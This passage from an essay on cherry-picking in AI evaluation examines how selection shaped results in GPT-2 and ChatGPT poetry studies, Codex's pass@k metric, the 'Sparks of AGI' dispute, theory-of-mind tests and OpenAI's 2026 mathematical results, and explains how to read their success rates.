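Another difficulty is that options are seldom equally good. If three of four paragraphs are gibberish, anyone would pick the fourth, so the choice reveals little about the person making it. Branwen therefore treated such figures as upper limits in a later essay on AI images, *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. For one illustration, he counted less than 20 bits for five to ten rounds of choosing among four images, less than 20 for a prompt of about eight words, and less than 65 in total. Counting the prompt improves on reporting only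 the number of tries, which ignores what the user contributed through the wording. His total still leaves out any prompts he tried and dropped.

### Chosen and random poems

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested how much selecting GPT-2's poems changes what readers think of the model. They gave the largest GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and generated several continuations of each. They showed one group of participants the continuation they agreed was best, and the other group one drawn at random from the same outputs.

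In one part of the experiment, 185 people read ten pairs of poems, each with one by a human and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for telling which was which. In another part, 384 people picked the poem they liked better in each pair. Choosing at random would give an average of 5 out of 10 in both parts.

| Average out of ten pairs | Random GPT-2 poems | Chosen GPT-2 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Origin identified correctly | 6.55 | 5.37 |
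| Human poem preferred | 6.69 | 6.23 |

Selection removed about three-quarters of people's advantage over guessing. It had less effect on their preferences, since they still preferred the human poem more than 60% of the time.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that people "cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry" is too broad, because people did tell random GPT-2 poems from human ones. Even with the chosen poems, their average was slightly above 5, and the result was close to statistical significance (p = 0.07), so a larger experiment might have found some ability to distinguish them. An earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink had put accuracy at 50.2%, but they had chosen all the GPT-2 poems, and the human poems came from untrained writers with little time.

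Köbis and Mossink don't state how many continuations they chose from, so their experiment shows that selection matters, but not how much selection produced the effect. It would be much more striking if picking the best of three explained the effect than if picking the best of 100 did. Each group also had only ten pairs, so the results for random poems depend partly on which ten came up.

Later models needed less selection. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems for each poet and discarded none. Each of 1,634 participants judged whether a human or AI had written each of ten poems, five by one of the poets and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. They were right 46.6% of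 the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than the poets' own.

In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems and scored ChatGPT's about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. Porter and Machery had not picked the poems for quality, so their selection can't explain these results. If anything, selection favoured the human poems, because they were by famous poets.

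The participants' inexperience probably mattered. About 90% read poetry a few times a year or less, and Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred ChatGPT's simpler poems and mistook the difficulty of the human ones for incoherence produced by a machine. Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Gary Marcus, titled his reply *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. His judgement is compatible with the experiments, which measured whether a poem could pass as human and please people who seldom read poetry. An expert might still have to read a great many generated poems to find one worth publishing.

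Short forms such as the 17-syllable haiku may also need less selection, because they leave less room for mistakes. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Chinese poetry, describes a 2023 experiment in which people could not reliably tell AI haiku from human ones. According to Porter and Machery, the AI haiku that people had helped to select or improve scored higher than human haiku in that experiment, and those made without human help scored about the same as human haiku.

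### Counting successes with pass@k

A program can test samples of computer code, so the count no longer depends on a reader's taste. Chen, Tworek and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. They gave Codex 164 programming problems, ran automatic tests on every answer, and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct.

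The formula for at least one success in n tries requires the true success rate, which has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues generated n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that none of the k samples is correct.

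If exactly one of ten samples is correct, nine of the ten possible picks at k = 1 miss it, so pass@1 is 10%. At k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible picks miss it, so pass@5 is 50%. At k = 10, every pick includes it, so pass@10 is 100%. The same ten samples can therefore be reported as 10% or 100%, so a pass@k score means little without its k.

The 100% doesn't guarantee that another ten samples would include a correct one. When the number of samples generated (n) equals k, a single problem can score only 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100, and averaged the estimates over all the problems.

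Chen and colleagues also reported that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and produced at least one correct answer for 77.5% with 100 samples. When they instead kept only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a selection much like GPT-3's "best of" setting, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra samples was therefore available only to someone who could test the answers.

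Allowing more tries can change which model scores higher. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare models on mathematics and coding problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did better on a single try, but the same models without that training often did better when both had many tries.

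The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k samples succeed. A model that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 43% at k = 8. Barres and colleagues use it in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, where a customer who gets a wrong answer can't pick a better one from another run.

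## The dispute over anecdotes in Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper (2023)

In March 2023, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by 14 Microsoft researchers (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), described GPT-4 as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do anything a human mind can. That claim was too broad for any single measure like pass@k, which requires a fixed set of problems and a test that marks each answer right or wrong. Critics objected that the paper relied on a collection of impressive examples. This account of the paper is based on those critics, interviews and news reports, not the paper itself.

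### What the authors did and claimed

Researchers at Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, began testing GPT-4 in 2022, while OpenAI was still developing it. They documented its behaviour for several months, according to a May 2023 New York Times story that Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. In one test, they asked how to arrange a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and placing the laptop on top. The researchers also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a letter in which Mahatma Gandhi supports an electron as a candidate for US president.

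In *AI Frontiers* (2023), a Microsoft Research podcast interview, lead author Sébastien Bubeck described another test, in which he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with code. The picture was abstract but recognisable. According to the New York Times, the researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, which it did.

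"Sparks of AGI" concluded from such tests that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in fields from mathematics to law and psychology, as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). According to WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), the paper cited standardized tests such as the bar exam as well as anecdotes, and acknowledged that GPT-4 could not do every human job.

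Bubeck also described failures. In one puzzle, GPT-4 gets a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and has to change one digit on the left to reach a new total. Changing the 3 to a 4, for example, gives 595. A person can try the six digits in turn, but Bubeck said GPT-4 named one more or less at random and then kept making mistakes to justify its choice.

### Selecting tasks

OpenAI's "10 tries" label for GPT-2 counted repeated runs of one prompt, but OpenAI did not state how many prompts it had tried. "Sparks of AGI" likewise did not report how many tasks and conversations the researchers had tried with GPT-4 and left out, which was a larger unknown than the number of runs per prompt.

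Suppose 14 researchers each try five new tasks a week for 20 weeks, or 1,400 tasks in all. If 10% of GPT-4's answers are impressive, they have 140 examples, nearly one for every page of a 155-page paper. If 60% of the answers are impressive, they have 840 examples and must drop most of them, so the paper could look much the same as it would at 10%.

Conversations add more choices because a researcher reads each answer before deciding what to ask next, and can follow up a good answer or abandon a bad one. For instance, the request to restore the unicorn's horn made sense only because GPT-4 had already drawn a decent unicorn.

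### What the critics objected to

Several critics accused the paper of relying on selected examples. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) objected that Bubeck and colleagues had credited GPT-4 with a very advanced theory of mind "based on a few anecdotal examples". Theory of mind is the ability to understand that other people have beliefs and feelings different from one's own. In *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists*, published on a personal website, Roland called the paper "a compilation of awe-inspiring comparisons" between GPT-4 and an earlier model, and complained that Bubeck and colleagues had not quantified the unicorn result or tried similar prompts.

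Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and one of Shapira's co-authors, told the New York Times that "Sparks of AGI" had called its own approach "subjective and informal". Like OpenAI's footnote about "meta-cherry-picking" in the GPT-2 post, that admission is honest but doesn't let readers work out a success rate. These critics complained that nobody could tell how typical the examples were. None of them showed that Bubeck and his colleagues had hidden bad results, and the failures Bubeck volunteered count against that suspicion.

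Outsiders also couldn't rerun the prompts on the same model. The New York Times reported that "Sparks of AGI" used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and that Microsoft considered the public version less powerful. A success on the weaker public model would still have supported the paper, but a failure was weak evidence against it because the difference between versions could explain the failure.

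Gary Marcus, who had tested GPT-3 with Ernest Davis, was more concerned about the training data. In an essay published shortly after the paper, he argued that nobody could seriously test its central claim because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data. If a puzzle and its solution were in that data, the model might have memorised the answer. Davis had also told him that OpenAI was starting to train on users' experiments, in which case a new question might enter the training data once someone had typed it in.

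The unicorn shows how hard this was to settle. Bubeck was "pretty sure" no TikZ unicorn existed online, and said further experiments had confirmed that GPT-4 drew it by itself. According to Roland, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell replied that there were plenty of TikZ drawings of fantasy animals for GPT-4 to learn from. Both could be right, since drawings of other animals would have given GPT-4 useful parts but not a whole unicorn. The restored horn is some evidence against simple copying, though Roland thought restoring it was no more remarkable than correcting a badly formed sentence.

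A later case shows that the worry about old answers was reasonable. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the answers were already on the internet. Weil deleted the post. Finding the existing answers was useful, but it was a different ability from solving open problems.

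Marcus and Sap also accused Microsoft of presenting publicity as research. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science", and Sap spoke of companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Bubeck and his co-author Peter Lee said they had chosen the phrase "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. A catchy title doesn't make the examples less genuine. Marcus's stronger objection was that the claim was so open to interpretation that one could ask whether a calculator was also an early, incomplete AGI. Without an agreed standard for AGI, even a complete record of every task would not have settled whether GPT-4 qualified.

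### Why the authors asked new questions

In the podcast, Bubeck gave two reasons for not relying on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The first was that the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. He said Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench collection to reveal whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could produce the code. The second was that he found most benchmarks too easy for GPT-4 and thought they missed abilities such as creativity and interaction with people. For example, a benchmark that asks for a film review has no single right answer to compare the model's text with, and the model's review may be better than the human one.

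He had a point about contamination. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench were in GPT-4's training data, as Ananya notes in the Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. Open-ended exploration can also reveal abilities nobody has thought to test. For example, few benchmark designers would have asked a text model to draw a unicorn in TikZ.

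This defence justifies asking new questions, but the critics' complaint was that the paper did not report how many had been asked. "Sparks of AGI" could have used 100 new tasks, fixed the list before running any of them, and reported all 100 results. For tasks without a single right answer, judges could have rated GPT-4's texts without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers could still have explored freely beforehand to decide what to test.

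### What one new success establishes

If the unicorn drawing was new, it proved that GPT-4 could combine its knowledge of unicorns and TikZ at least once, because such code, like the code for Sharif Shameem's web pages, is very unlikely to appear by chance. But the drawing is only weak evidence of how often GPT-4 could do this, since one success in one try is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 2.5%. If the researcher made several attempts or picked the unicorn from many tasks, even that lower limit is too high.

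An overall success rate doesn't show how far the ability extends. Suppose someone asks GPT-4 to draw ten different objects, ten times each, and gets 50 good drawings. GPT-4 may have drawn five objects well every time and failed at the other five, or it may have drawn each object well half the time. More tries wouldn't help with the difficult objects in the first case, but a few tries would usually be enough in the second. Even a perfect score would apply only to drawing in TikZ, while the paper's claim also covered medicine and law.

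In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) examined a different kind of supposed evidence for AGI, meaningful patterns in the numbers inside a language model. They found that much simpler models, including ones nobody had linked to AGI, also contained patterns that could predict outside facts. Their experiment doesn't explain away the unicorn, which is an output rather than an internal pattern, but the same check applies to outputs, because an example is better evidence of general intelligence if simpler systems can't produce it.

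The critics' examples have the same limits. WIRED printed a conversation in which ChatGPT, asked for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter, gave only four that fit. The magazine tried the test on GPT-4 "multiple times" with different wordings. It reported that GPT-4 often apologised and listed wrong answers to follow-up questions even when its first list was entirely correct, but didn't give the number of runs or failures. Readers can tell that the mistake happened more than once, but not whether it happened in a third of conversations or nearly all.

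### Counted trials on altered puzzles

Shapira and colleagues tested theory of mind with scored questions instead of anecdotes. They gave six kinds of task to 15 language models, including GPT-4. Some of the tasks came from the false-belief test that psychologists use with children. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's mistaken belief will say that Sally will look in the basket.

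An earlier study by Michal Kosinski found that newer models did well on such stories, but the character was mistaken in all of his stories. In one type, a container has the wrong label, and a character who can't see inside reads it. A model could answer every question about the character's belief correctly by repeating the label, without understanding beliefs.

To rule out this shortcut, Shapira and colleagues added stories in which the label was correct and others with a small change that let the character know the truth. For example, if a bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, the character can see that it contains popcorn. They took the idea for these changes from Tomer Ullman, who had shown that a few of them could make a model fail. Their set contained 183 questions based on 40 stories, and the models did worse on the altered stories. They concluded that the models had some ability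 to reason about beliefs but often relied on shallow cues.

The altered stories were also selected, since their designers were looking for cases that models would get wrong. The results are good evidence that the ability was not robust, but they don't show how often GPT-4 misread people in ordinary conversation.

For two other tests, Shapira and colleagues drew questions at random from existing collections. SocialIQa has questions about motives and reactions in everyday situations, and ToMi has stories in which someone moves an object. They asked for the answer directly as a multiple choice or had the model reason step by step first:

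| Test and method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa, multiple choice | 67% | 79% |
| SocialIQa, step by step | 69% | 72% |
| ToMi, multiple choice | 70% | 70% |
| ToMi, step by step | 73% | 73% |

GPT-4 led by 12 percentage points in the first row and had no lead on ToMi. With a few hundred questions, the three-point gap in the second row could easily be chance. Someone would therefore have found a large advance in social reasoning if they reported only the first row, and none if they reported only the last two.

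Other researchers tested GPT-4 on familiar tasks with changed rules. In an experiment that Ananya describes, GPT-4 had to add numbers such as 27 and 62 in base 10 and in base 9, where each column carries over at nine instead of ten. The answer is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. GPT-4 beat chance in both but did far better in base 10, which suggests that its skill depended partly on familiar sums.

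Nouha Dziri's team tested GPT-4 and two earlier models on multiplication problems of varying length. The models were perfect with one- and two-digit numbers but got hardly any answers right with four- and five-digit ones.

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how well current ones perform. In his 2023 interview, Bubeck said GPT-4 had not crossed the "very clear frontier" of proving theorems that humans didn't know how to prove. By 2026, models had proved such theorems.

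### 372 results from 4,000 problems

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical proofs by a model it was still developing, each for a problem on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. If so, the success rate was 2% and each proof cost up to $100,000 with the failures included, though this would not affect whether the proofs are correct.

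For its next release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model: about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

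Readers can therefore calculate that the model made publishable progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000. In another 27% of the 372, the model solved special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate by more than a third, so the standard for success matters as much as the total number of problems.

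The day after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". That was too strong, because the total implies that about 91% of the problems have no published result. But it doesn't show what happened on those 3,628 or so problems. The model may have reported that it was stuck, or it may have produced wrong proofs that someone had to find and discard. Wrong proofs would waste much more time for a mathematician without a quick way to check them.

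Marcus's criticism of the procedure was better supported. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts. They put the average computation at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, so the agent could try and abandon many approaches in a run started by "a single prompt". They estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

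The 9.3% rate is precise for these 4,000 problems but may not hold for others. The same model would score higher on a collection with more easy problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier, but the two rates are comparable only if the problems were equally hard.

One remedy is to let outsiders choose the problems. Earlier in 2026, a group of mathematicians did so with First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI estimated in *First Proof submissions* that its model had solved at least five. OpenAI couldn't drop the hard problems from the total, but it used several versions of a model still in training, and its staff sometimes suggested strategies for retries. The result is therefore closer to a best-of-several score than to a single-try success rate.

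The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of success, because some depend on others. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 within a day because one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Counting problems instead of manuscripts reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release.

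Readers can check an individual proof directly, so they don't need a success rate to judge it. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A success rate is more useful for predicting how the model will do on the next problem. The most famous result is a poor basis for that prediction, because OpenAI stated that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. In that result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out.
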